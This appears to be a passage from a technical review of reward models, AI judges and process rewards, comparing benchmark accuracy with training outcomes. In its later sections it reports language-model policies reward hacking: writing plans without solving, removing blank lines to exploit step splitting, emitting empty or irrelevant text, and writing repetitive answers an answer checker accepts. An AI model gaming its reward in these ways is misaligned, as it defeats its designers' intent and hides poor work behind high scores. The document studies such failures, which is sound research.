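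Luo and colleagues confirmed the diagnosis with a fix. They re-rendered each attempt with the other objects back in their starting positions, so opening the wrong drawer no longer looked like progress. Training on Robometer's scores for these edited images raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9 points.

The effect also carried over to a physical robot arm. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% of attempts to 24.2% with the policies trained on Robometer, but only to 10.0% with those trained on task completion. In a second simulated task, stacking cubes, the researchers used the untrained policy's attempts to predict which of three layouts would cause trouble. Training on Robometer raised wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69% in that layout and eliminated them in the other two.

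### Testing across and within attempts

*Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg and colleagues, 2026) tested a vision-based reward in two ways. The first test measured pairwise accuracy on moments from the same task, including moments from different attempts. Accuracy was above 80% when the intended rewards of the two moments differed by 0.06 to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The second test used only moments from the same attempt and measured Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Without ties, a tau of 0.5 means that 75% of the pairs are in the right order.

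Tau was much lower for attempts by a random policy than for attempts by an expert, although the training data included both. A random policy makes little progress, so the reward has to distinguish moments of almost equal value. A policy that learns from scratch also starts out acting at random, so its early training depends on these difficult comparisons, which accuracy pooled across attempts does little to measure.

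Pairwise accuracy, the pooled measure, can also give the worse result of the two. On a drawer-closing task left out of training, it fell from 0.93 to 0.51, which is chance level. Tau fell from 0.82 to 0.47, still well above its chance level of 0. Krack and colleagues explain that the intended reward for this task is mostly all-or-nothing and almost always zero in random attempts, whereas the learned reward varies smoothly.

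They also trained policies on eight familiar tasks and solved most of them, including some that policies trained only on a success reward did not solve. But they used the learned reward only for potential shaping, added to a correct success signal. Shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, so a misleading potential would mainly slow learning down, although this guarantee doesn't strictly hold here because camera images may not show everything relevant. The experiment shows that the learned reward can speed up training, but not that it would be safe to use alone.

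*Event2Reward* (2026) describes a reward model that ranked the successful attempt above the failed one in 98.3% of held-out comparisons on four robot tasks. Policies trained with this model still did worse than policies trained with a version that had learned from comparisons of progress between steps (an average area under the evaluation curve of 19.4% versus 36.7%). The held-out comparisons tested only the model's output for whole attempts, but the policy's reward came from a separate output that estimated progress at each moment.

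### Benchmark scores and trained language models

The most extensive comparison for language models comes from Malik and colleagues, who tested whether scores on their benchmark, RewardBench 2, predict how useful a reward model is. The scores did predict usefulness for best-of-16 selection, in which a reward model picks one of 16 answers to each question. Across 113 reward models choosing among answers from the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT to questions about math, coding, facts and other subjects, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. Scores on the benchmark's math questions predicted performance on math and coding especially well.

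Training gave a more complicated result. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same language model with PPO, a common policy gradient algorithm. Before training, it scored 54.1 on average across nine tests:

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Score after PPO | Best-of-16 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine decent ones from the Tulu family, trained on similar prompts | 50–69 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
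| Three weak ones from the Tulu family | 6–42 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |
| Three based on Llama 8B Instruct | 69–73 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |
| Two from the Tulu family, trained on different prompts | 66–67 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |

The benchmark identified the weak reward models, including some that the researchers had deliberately trained on reversed labels. Among the nine decent ones, scoring 69 rather than 50 made no visible difference to the resulting policy. The three with the highest scores produced some of the worst policies.

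A single correlation would again be misleading. The benchmark score and the result after PPO correlate at 0.72 across all 17 runs, but at −0.72 without the three weak reward models.

The Llama-based reward models are the most informative case, because both experiments used the same language model. They were the best of the 17 at choosing among that model's original answers, so their rankings of those answers were probably sound. The problem seems to have started during training, when the answers changed. This suggests missing coverage, but PPO may also have worked poorly with these rewards for another reason. Malik and colleagues tried a weaker penalty for moving away from the original model, and the gap remained. Using the reward model to score both the good and the bad policies, as Tien and colleagues did, would help separate the two explanations.

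Shang and colleagues later found that accuracy usually predicted reinforcement learning results better when they weighted errors by their likely harm to training, although the correlation could still be weak.

Reward models with similar accuracy can also train quite different policies. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) compares two versions of a reward model, with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters. They did about equally well on preference tests, but the larger one was clearly better for reinforcement learning. *ResponseRank* (2025) tests a method that also learns the strength of each preference. On simulated control tasks, the method improved accuracy only slightly, mostly within the margin of error, but led to better policies. The paper suggests that the method's rewards were better shaped for training, which would not show up in accuracy because accuracy doesn't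 measure the size of the gaps between scores.

In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), methods that differed markedly in how well they predicted preferences all led to policies of similar quality across 12 control tasks. The policies learned from a fixed set of recorded behavior, and this data or the optimizer may have limited all of them equally.

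### Refitting the reward as the policy moves

If missing coverage is the problem, one remedy is to collect new labels for whatever the policy now does. This is expensive, so Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reuse the old labels but give them different weights. The original policy π₁ wrote the answers in the labeled pairs. When training has produced a new policy π_i, they refit the reward model and multiply each pair's loss by

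$$w=\frac{\pi_i(y_c\mid x)\,\pi_i(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_1(y_c\mid x)\,\pi_1(y_r\mid x)}.$$

If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to write the chosen answer and three times as likely to write the rejected one, the pair counts six times as much. This weighting focuses the reward model's training on the kinds of answers the policy currently gives. This matters when the reward model is too simple to match human preferences everywhere, because the best overall fit depends on which answers count most. In that case, even unlimited labels for the original policy's answers may not lead to the best policy.

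Ackermann and colleagues first tried this on a toy problem in which the policy picks a point in a square. As the policy moved, the learned reward became less accurate on the policy's current choices, and the intended reward rose and then fell. Reweighting restored the accuracy, and after three rounds the policy was close to the best possible. This is direct evidence of missing coverage, because they measured accuracy on the current policy's choices instead of on a fixed test set.

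They then trained language models to summarize texts, using a large reward model in place of human judges. For the smallest language model, ordinary PPO produced summaries that beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time. With two rounds of refitting, this rose to 73.6%. The method also improved on PPO in tests with larger models and with a chatbot.

However, the method includes another change. PPO normally penalizes the policy for moving away from the original model, whereas Ackermann and colleagues measured the penalty from the most recent policy after each round. They tested this change separately in single runs:

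| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the new penalty and the original reward model | 67.5% |
| Full method, one refit | 68.6% |
| Full method, two refits | 71.7% |

Most of the improvement from the first refit therefore came from the new penalty.

The weights in the language experiments were also very mild. Extreme weights make the fit unstable, so the researchers raised them to the power of 0.001. A pair that is a million times as likely under the new policy then counts at most 1.4% more than a pair that is equally likely under both. Raising the power to as much as 0.03 gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.3%, with no clear trend. The language results therefore give much weaker support than the toy problem does for the claim that reweighting repairs missing coverage. Reweighting also can't add behavior that the data lack. If no labeled trajectory in Feeding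 showed the spoon behind the head, no choice of weights would reveal that the learned reward was wrong there.

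## Does agreement across prompts show that a scorer can pick the best answer to one prompt?

Agreement across prompts does not show that a scorer can pick the best answer to one prompt. Landesberg tested an AI judge on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Its scores correlated with reference labels at 0.47 across all answers, which many teams would accept. But when it picked one of four answers to each prompt, its improvement over random picking was only about a fifth of what perfect selection would have achieved.

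Conversely, when designers select training data from a pool of many prompts, the scorer that best ranks answers to the same prompt may choose a worse set than another scorer would.

### Choosing among four answers

Two of the four candidate answers to each prompt came from the same language model, Llama-3.3-70B, with the same instructions. A third came from that model with different instructions, and the fourth from a larger Llama model. The judge was a fixed version of OpenAI's GPT-5, which gave each answer its own score from 0 to 100. Landesberg compared these scores with labels between 0 and 1 from an earlier evaluation.

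Top-1 accuracy is the share of prompts for which the judge picks the answer with the highest label. Recovery measures how much the picks improve quality:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{E[O_{\text{judge}}]-E[O_{\text{random}}]}{E[O_{\text{best}}]-E[O_{\text{random}}]}$$

Here O is the label of the selected answer, and the averages are over all prompts. Recovery is 0% for a judge that does no better than random picking and 100% for one that always picks the best answer.

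The two measures can differ a lot. Suppose four answers to a prompt have labels of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, so a random pick averages about 0.74. Picking the second-best answer gives a recovery of −27%. If the labels were 0.90, 0.89, 0.88 and 0.10, picking the second-best answer would give 95%.

The GPT-5 judge had these results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Global correlation | 0.47 |
| Within-prompt correlation | 0.27 |
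| Top-1 accuracy (25% by chance) | 31.6% |
| Recovery | 21.0% |
| Pairs of answers with tied scores | 66.5% |

Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. By the earlier formula for pooled correlation, they therefore contributed about 0.41 of the global correlation of 0.47, and differences within prompts contributed 0.06. The global correlation would still have been 0.41 if the judge's within-prompt correlation had been zero, and only 0.63 if it had been perfect.

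An auditor can raise a scorer's global correlation without helping it pick better answers. When Landesberg recalibrated five judges' scores with order-preserving functions, global correlations rose by about 23% on average, but recovery stayed almost unchanged.

Recovery can also mislead if the candidates are unrealistic. Adding a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt's candidates raised the GPT-5 judge's recovery from 21.0% to 67.2% and its global correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at choosing among the original four answers. Audits should therefore use candidates like those the system will have to choose among.

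### Ties

The judge used only about 20 different scores, and it often gave similar answers the same one. When the top score is tied, the system has to pick among the tied answers at random. Tie-aware agreement accounts for this by counting each tie as half right:

$$p_{\text{eff}}=(1-t)\,p_{\text{nt}}+\tfrac12\,t$$

where t is the share of tied pairs and p_nt is the judge's accuracy on the other pairs. The judge was right on 67.6% of untied pairs, which sounds useful. But with two thirds of pairs tied, the formula gives about 56%, close to the 55.2% that Landesberg reports.

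One possible remedy is to show the judge both answers and ask which is better. Landesberg compared the two methods on 7,000 pairs:

| | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Tied pairs | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Accuracy on untied pairs | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Tie-aware agreement | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery, best of two | 21.1% | 61.2% |

When the judge scored answers separately, it gave both answers the same score in 3,662 pairs where the labels favored one. When it compared the answers directly, it gave a preference on nearly all of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time. So the judge could often tell apart answers it had scored equally.

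The improvement from pairwise comparison may not extend to larger sets of candidates. In a stricter test with four answers per prompt, comparing all six pairs did worse than scoring each answer separately. Recovery was 12.3% versus 26.2% for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, and 68.6% versus 79.8% for GPT-5 on 40 prompts. Comparing pairs also used more than twice as many tokens. The GPT-5 sample is very small, and its 79.8% is so far from the 21.0% in the main study that neither figure should be taken as typical of the model. In another analysis, with 3,741 prompts, comparisons did better, at 51.3% versus 20.7%, but almost none of those prompts had all six comparisons.

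Breaking ties alone is not enough. On 500 prompts, averaging five separate scores for each answer reduced the share of prompts with a tied top score from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Landesberg partly blames the coarse scale, but rounding continuous scores to 20 levels in a simulation lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%. The bigger problem seems to be that the judge gave many competing answers the same few scores.

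### How much within-prompt agreement is enough?

In an idealized case, recovery equals the within-prompt correlation. Suppose that the quality O of each answer follows a standard normal distribution and that its score is

$$S=\rho\,O+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z,$$

where Z is independent noise with the same distribution and ρ is the within-prompt correlation. An answer with score S then has an expected quality of ρS, so the selected answer has an expected quality of ρ times the expected highest score. Scores and qualities have the same distribution, so the expected highest score equals the expected highest quality. Recovery is therefore ρ.

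Landesberg tested five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Global correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70b | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

For every judge, the within-prompt correlation was within six percentage points of recovery, while the global correlation was 11 to 23 points above it. However, the five judges ranked in the same order by global correlation as by recovery. A designer could have used the global correlation to choose the best of these five, but not to predict how much that judge would help.

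The idealized rule can also fail badly. GPT-4.1-nano had a within-prompt correlation of 0.29 with GPT-5.2's labels but a recovery of only 2%. A pilot with four answers from a single model, which is how designers often use best-of-n, had a global correlation of 0.70, a within-prompt correlation of 0.29 and a recovery of 2.2%. The pilot covered only 24 prompts, so its exact figures are unreliable. Auditors should measure recovery directly rather than infer it from a correlation. For settings like the main study only, Landesberg suggests that best-of-four selection becomes worthwhile at a within-prompt correlation of roughly 0.4.

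The gap between global and within-prompt correlation should shrink when most of the variance lies within prompts. On 512 math problems with 32 answers each, only 30% of the variance in correctness was between problems. The global correlation was 0.38, the within-prompt correlation was 0.30, and recovery was 30%.

An operator might try to limit the damage by having a trusted scorer check the prompts where the judge seems unsure. The gap between the judge's top two scores was little help in finding these prompts, partly because it was almost always zero. Asking the judge for a range around each score worked better. When the trusted scorer could check a quarter of the prompts, choosing those with the widest ranges captured 26% of the possible gain over checking random prompts, while choosing those with the smallest score gaps captured 5%.

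These results cover one round of selection with a fixed judge, not repeated optimization against it. The labels are also imperfect measures of quality, and errors in them could make the judge look worse at choosing answers than it is.

### The same problem in translation

Researchers who evaluate machine translation have dealt with this problem for years. They score translations with automatic metrics and check the metrics against human ratings. Their test sets contain many segments, usually single sentences, each translated by several systems. A segment corresponds to a prompt, and a translation to an answer.

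*Ties Matter* (2023) defines three ways to compute segment-level agreement, which judges a metric on individual translations. System-level agreement instead compares averages:

| Measure | What it correlates |
|---|---|
| Segment-level, no grouping | Metric and human scores for all translations at once |
| Segment-level, grouped by segment | Scores for translations of the same segment, averaged over segments |
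| Segment-level, grouped by system | Scores for translations by the same system, averaged over systems |
| System-level | Each system's average metric score and average human score |

Segment-level agreement corresponds to within-prompt correlation when it is grouped by segment. Without grouping, it corresponds to global correlation and has the same weakness, despite its name.

Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024), in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, demonstrated the weakness by training a metric to predict human ratings from the source sentence alone. The metric could learn which sentences systems tend to translate well, but it could not compare translations of the same sentence because it gave them all the same score.

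They then ranked this model among the metrics submitted to a 2023 competition at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), using Chinese-to-English translations. Metrics with statistically indistinguishable results shared a rank:

| Grouping | Rank of the source-only model | Rank of GEMBA-MQM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 7 |
| By system | 3 | 9 |
| By segment | 14 (last) | 1 |

GEMBA-MQM uses the language model GPT-4, without training on human ratings. Perrella and colleagues suggest that this makes it less likely to use shortcuts such as sentence difficulty. Without grouping, it ranked below a model that had no access to the translations, but it tied for first place when grouping by segment was used.

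The competition's early editions avoided the problem because annotators ranked translations of the same sentence. When annotators began to rate each translation separately, researchers could compare translations of different sentences, and the organizers did not group translations in 2021 and 2023. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) uses the source-only model to test new agreement measures, which should rank that model low.

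### Ranking systems

A metric that is poor at judging single translations can still be good at ranking systems. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) reports that for translation into English, BLEU (a metric based on word overlap with a reference translation) correlated above 0.9 with human ratings at the system level but below 0.5 at the segment level. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) also found much lower correlations for segments than for systems. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) reports that in summarization, comparing documents can lead to different conclusions from comparing systems.

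Averaging explains much of the gap. Suppose every answer from system A is 3 points better than system B's answer to the same prompt, and a judge's scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 20 points. The judge prefers A's answer on only 54% of prompts. But over 500 prompts, A has a 99% chance of getting the higher average score, because the errors mostly cancel.

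If the judge also favors B by 4 points, its accuracy on single prompts falls only from 54% to 49%, but the probability that it ranks the systems correctly falls from 99% to 21%. More prompts would make a wrong ranking even more likely. How errors are spread across systems can therefore affect the ranking more than the number of errors does.

*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) compared 48 versions of AI judges and reward models on answers from 63 systems to 500 prompts. The best judge's ranking of the systems had a Kendall's tau of 0.83 with the ranking from human votes, so it put about 91% of pairs of systems in the same order as the human votes did. Judges that were better at choosing between answers on RewardBench were not always better at ranking systems. This comparison is imperfect because the prompts for the judges differed somewhat from RewardBench's, and some developers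 may have tuned their reward models to that benchmark.

A ranking of a few systems provides little evidence about a judge's bias. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), five AI judges gave verdicts on 4,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used each judge's verdicts to rank nine systems. Compared with the human ranking, the judges' rankings put between 2 and 15 of the 36 pairs of systems in the wrong order (tau from 0.889 down to 0.167). The researchers then simulated judges that had the same rates of ties and errors but made their errors at random. Every real judge's tau was within the range for the simulated judges, so the researchers could not tell from the rankings alone whether the errors were systematic.

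In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that reward model researchers should learn from this literature and report segment-level performance. Each comparison in RewardBench 2 is between answers to the same prompt, which makes the benchmark closer to segment-level agreement grouped by segment, though Gehrmann considers it closer to a system-level test because it reports overall accuracy. His objection that accuracy ignores the size of the gaps between scores is stronger.

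### Selecting data across prompts

Designers often filter training data by pooling answers to many prompts and keeping, say, the 30% with the highest scores. Like rejection sampling from a pooled list, this depends on how scores compare between prompts. Bradley-Terry training does not determine each prompt's offset (a number added to all its answers' scores), because the loss depends only on score differences between answers to the same prompt. But a large enough offset would put all of one prompt's answers, even the worst, at the top of the pooled list.

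Fitting scores to ratings removes this freedom. For n answers to one prompt, with scores r_j, ratings h_j and errors e_j = r_j − h_j, the average squared error splits into two parts:

$$\frac1n\sum_j e_j^2=\frac1n\sum_j(e_j-\bar e)^2+(\bar r-\bar h)^2$$

Suppose two answers have ratings of 4 and 2 but scores of 1 and −1. The first part is 0 because the scores differ by 2, as the ratings do, but the second is 9 because the average score is 3 points below the average rating.

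Designers sometimes want a loss to ignore a shared offset. In *V0*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) train a model to predict whether a given language model will solve a given problem. The predictor could do fairly well by learning only which language models are strong. To prevent this, they add a Bradley-Terry loss that compares problems for the same language model, so that the language model's overall strength cancels out. A second loss penalizes predictions that are too high or too low overall, because some uses of the predictor need accurate probabilities.

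Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested whether learning the right levels improves pooled selection. They trained versions of the same small language models as reward models on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers' helpfulness from 0 to 4. One version used both parts of the squared error. Another used only the first part, leaving out the prompt averages. A third used averages that the researchers had shuffled among prompts. They then selected the top-scoring 30% of answers to 1,123 new prompts:

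| Training | Model size (parameters) | Within-prompt pairwise accuracy | Average rating of selected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct averages | 1.7 billion | 75.3% | 3.345 |
| Shuffled averages | 1.7 billion | 74.7% | 3.234 |
| No averages | 1.7 billion | 76.1% | 3.226 |
| Correct averages | 0.6 billion | 73.4% | 3.297 |
| Shuffled averages | 0.6 billion | 73.7% | 3.175 |
| No averages | 0.6 billion | 74.2% | 3.202 |

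At both sizes, the version with the highest within-prompt accuracy selected worse answers than the version with correct averages. The average rating would have been 2.85 with random selection and 3.81 with perfect selection. For the larger model, recovery on the pooled selection was 52% with correct averages and 39% without averages. The version with correct averages did better in all five repetitions at each size.

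Accuracy differed by at most about one percentage point, so these results mainly show that within-prompt accuracy does not capture an important difference. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained the models on preference pairs from a related dataset, HelpSteer2, the version with correct averages did best on both measures.

### Subtracting the prompt average

Since global correlation misled auditors in best-of-n selection, a designer might subtract each prompt's average score from its answers' scores before using them. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried this on six existing reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each prompt, they generated twelve extra answers and subtracted the average score of those answers from the scores of the original ones. This did not change how the answers to any prompt ranked.

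The selected answers got worse for all six models. In this test, the models selected 454 of 1,512 answers from HelpSteer's validation set:

| Reward model | Share of selected answers replaced | Average rating of dropped answers | Average rating of added answers | Change in average rating of the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 | 50% | 3.31 | 2.65 | −0.33 |
| Skywork-Llama | 50% | 3.24 | 2.71 | −0.26 |
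| Tulu-3 | 38% | 3.15 | 2.76 | −0.15 |
| ArmoRM | 28% | 3.30 | 2.84 | −0.13 |
| URM | 31% | 3.27 | 2.79 | −0.15 |
| DPA | 23% | 3.21 | 2.92 | −0.07 |

Apart from rounding, the last column is the share replaced times the difference between the added and dropped answers. The subtraction removed about three quarters of the first model's advantage over random selection. The same method lowered quality for two newer AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5.

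The first three models learned only from pairwise preferences, so their training loss didn't determine the offsets. Their scores still contained useful information about which prompts had good answers. Each model uses the same network to score answers to every prompt, so what it learns about good answers to one prompt can carry over to others.

That information isn't always reliable. On HelpSteer2, human ratings hardly differed between prompts on average, yet between-prompt differences made up 34% to 64% of the variance in the six models' scores. Most of the reward models tested there also gave lower average scores to answers to longer prompts, although people rated those answers about as highly as answers to shorter prompts. When real quality hardly differs between prompts, such score differences could make pooled selection worse.

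Other tests mostly gave the same result as HelpSteer. The subtraction lowered the pass rate for following precise instructions by 6 to 11 percentage points for all six models. It also lowered the average coverage of key content in news summaries for five models, clearly for four of them, and ArmoRM showed no clear change.

Better-selected data may not lead to a better trained model. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found no difference between language models they trained on data selected with and without the subtraction, but the AI judges in that test were too inconsistent to rule out a difference. Pooled selection also favors prompts that already have good answers. A designer who wants a model to improve on difficult prompts may prefer to keep some answers to every prompt, even if this lowers the average rating.

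### Which measure for which use

Offsets cancel only when every system answers the same prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski gave five language models different mixes of prompts in each of 20 trials and ranked the models by average score. The ranking differed from the one on the full set of prompts in 0 to 12 trials, depending on the reward model.

Fixed score thresholds have a similar problem. Thresholds that kept 30% of answers in one half of the HelpSteer data kept 26% to 35% in the other half. On HelpSteer2, the same thresholds kept 46% to 60% of answers for five of the six models.

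*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) argues that researchers should classify an agreement measure by its meaning and intended use, not by whether its formula contains scores for single segments. On that principle, the use of a score determines what an auditor should measure:

| Use of the score | Agreement to measure | Do prompt offsets matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Picking one of n answers to a prompt | Recovery and top-1 accuracy on realistic candidates, with within-prompt correlation and tie rate to explain them | No |
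| Reinforcement learning with a baseline for each prompt | Within-prompt correlation on the current policy's answers, including the size of score gaps | Not for the average update |
| Ranking systems on the same prompts | Agreement between system rankings, and bias toward particular systems | No |
| Ranking systems on different prompts | Agreement with a trusted ranking of the systems on a shared set of prompts | Yes |
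| Keeping the top share of a pooled list | Average trusted rating of the selected answers, and how many prompts they cover | Yes |
| Accepting answers above a fixed score | Share of answers accepted and their trusted ratings, measured on the new prompts | Yes |

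## What goes wrong when scores for steps or criteria are added into one number?

Designers often score an answer by adding up scores for its steps or for criteria such as accuracy and tone. High scores on some parts can then make up for a low score on another. This is fine when the parts can substitute for one another, but when one bad part ruins the whole answer, a policy can raise its total score while its answers stay useless.

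### Combining step scores

*VersaPRM* (2025) defines a process reward model as a function that turns a solution with k steps into k numbers between 0 and 1. Their meaning depends on the training labels. Some models learn from judgments of whether each step is correct, such as the human labels in PRM800K, a dataset of math solutions. Others learn from Monte Carlo estimates, where a program completes the solution many times from a given step and records how often the final answer is right. This second kind of score estimates the chance of success from that step, so it resembles the value of a state more than a reward.

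Designers have to combine the step scores to compare whole solutions. Suppose a model scores three solutions to one problem. Solution A is short and correct, with three steps scored 0.90 each. Solution B has 19 steps scored 0.95 each and one fatal error scored 0.10. Solution C is long and correct, with 20 steps scored 0.95 each.

| Rule | A: short, correct | B: long, one fatal step | C: long, correct |
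|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.70 | 18.15 | 19.00 |
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Product | 0.73 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Geometric mean | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Last step | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The sum puts B far ahead of A, mainly because B has more steps. The mean also puts B slightly ahead, since 19 good steps dilute the bad one. The product and the minimum both put B last. But the product also penalizes length, so it scores A twice as high as C, even though every step of C is better. The geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n scores) corrects for length, but it would put B ahead of A if B had 49 good steps instead of 19.

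### How a sum rewards thinking without solving

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, noticed that people usually test process reward models with one rule and train policies with another. In best-of-n selection, they typically score a solution by its worst step. Standard reinforcement learning instead credits each step with the sum of its own reward and all later ones:

$$Q(s_t,a_t)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma^{\,i-t}r_i\Big].$$

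Cheng and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a solution from their own training runs. The first three steps lay out an approach, and the other six carry it out and make mistakes. Their model can give negative scores, and it gave them to the wrong steps. The last two columns show the credit for each step, without discounting and before subtracting a baseline:

| Step | Score | Credit, sum rule | Credit, softened minimum rule |
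|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (thinking) | 0.97 | +2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (thinking) | 0.75 | +1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (thinking) | 0.99 | +0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 (solving) | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 (solving) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 (solving) | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 (solving) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 (solving) | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 (solving) | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

The sum rule gives positive credit only to the thinking steps, so the policy learns to do more thinking and less solving, even though the step scores are reasonable. Stopping after the third step would have raised the solution's total from 2.54 to 2.71, and every further well-scored thinking step would have added to it.

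### The minimum rule

Cheng and colleagues propose to maximize the expected score of the worst step, E[min(r₁, …, rₙ)]. If w is the worst step, the credit for step t is

$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t\le w\\ 0 & \text{if } t>w.\end{cases}$$

Steps up to the worst one share its score because they led to it. Later steps get nothing because they don't affect the minimum. To avoid rewriting the training code, the researchers approximate this rule by reweighting the scores and then summing them as usual:

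$$r_i^{*}=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j}e^{-r_j/T}}\;r_i.$$

The temperature T controls how much weight goes to low scores. As T approaches zero, the total approaches the minimum, and as T grows, it approaches the mean. The solution above has a mean of 0.28 and a minimum of −0.70. The table uses T = 1, which gives a total of about −0.14. The researchers used T = 0.1 in training, which gives about −0.66. Every step of this wrong solution now becomes less likely, and the first wrong step gets the largest reduction.

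Under the minimum rule, padding a solution with extra steps can lower its score but never raise it. However, the rule doesn't reward finishing. The three thinking steps alone have a minimum of 0.75, while the full attempt has a minimum of −0.70. A policy can therefore still gain by stopping early, unless the process reward model gives low scores to unfinished solutions.

### What happened in training

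Cheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on PRM800K, and it did well on the usual tests. When it picked one of 1,024 answers to each MATH benchmark question, 62.6% of its picks were correct, compared with 57.4% for choosing the most common answer. It also slightly beat the previous best score on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step.

They then trained three language models on about 8,000 math problems. With the sum rule, training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed after 25 steps, whether or not they also rewarded correct final answers. By step 80, the average benchmark score had fallen to around 30, below the untrained model's 39.5. With the minimum rule, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps and reached a given accuracy in about 30% of the steps that training on final answers needed.

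This table shows average accuracy on five math benchmarks (MATH-500, Minerva Math, OlympiadBench, AIME24 and AMC23), all with the minimum rule where process rewards are involved. The last column combines process rewards with checks of the final answer on a tenth of the problems:

| Language model | Untrained | Process rewards | Final-answer rewards | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
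| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they leave out any later decline. The averages also don't show which benchmarks improved. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the combination beat final-answer rewards by an average of 5.0 points, but 4.5 of those came from AMC23, where it answered 33 of 40 questions correctly and final-answer rewards got 24.

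The collapse is strong evidence against the plain sum, but it has two possible causes, both of which Cheng and colleagues mention. One is the incentive to think without solving, and the other is that sums grow with the number of steps, which makes the training updates larger and less stable. Training on the mean would help separate the two causes, because a mean stays on the scale of a single score but still lets good steps offset bad ones.

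They found three kinds of reward hacking:

| What the policy wrote | Cause, according to Cheng and colleagues | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Plans and formulas, but no calculation | The sum rule favors steps that resemble thinking | The minimum rule |
| The whole solution as one very long step | The baseline penalized answers with more steps | A baseline computed over tokens, not steps |
| "Thank you," "Happy Birthday," or nothing at all | The model scores each step without knowing that nothing follows | Final-answer rewards on some problems |

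The policy produced the one-step answers by exploiting how the software splits a solution. The software starts a new step at each blank line, so the policy stopped writing blank lines.

Empty or irrelevant answers eventually appeared in every run that used only process rewards, even with the minimum rule. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they appeared at step 270, when the process reward rose while the share of correct answers dropped sharply. Final-answer rewards prevented such answers but not every failure. In a run with doubled process rewards, the policy began producing long, repetitive answers that the answer checker accepted as correct, and training collapsed within five updates.

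*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) later used the same minimum rule with two process reward models. Both learned from the same solutions, one with human step labels and the other with a language model's own estimates of where the first error was. They were almost equally good at choosing among eight answers (60.0% and 60.1% average accuracy). But when Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on their rewards, the policy started exploiting the model with human labels in fewer than 50 training steps, while training with the other finished without signs of hacking. On the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, policies eventually exploited both. So the minimum rule doesn't delay hacking by any dependable amount, and a best-of-eight test doesn't show how long a policy can train on a reward model before exploiting it.

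### Adding step scores to a final reward

Designers often add a bonus for good steps to a reward for the final result. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, did this for an agent that edits movie trailers. An AI judge scored each turn of the agent's work, and the advantage of a turn was

$$A_{i,t}=A_i^{\text{outcome}}+\lambda A_{i,t}^{\text{process}}.$$

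They kept the weight λ at 0.5 in one version and lowered it to zero between updates 20 and 30 in another:

| | Outcome only | Fixed weight | Weight lowered to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average final score | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |
| Tool calls per run | 52 | 166 | 100 |
| Runs that hit a limit before finishing | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% |

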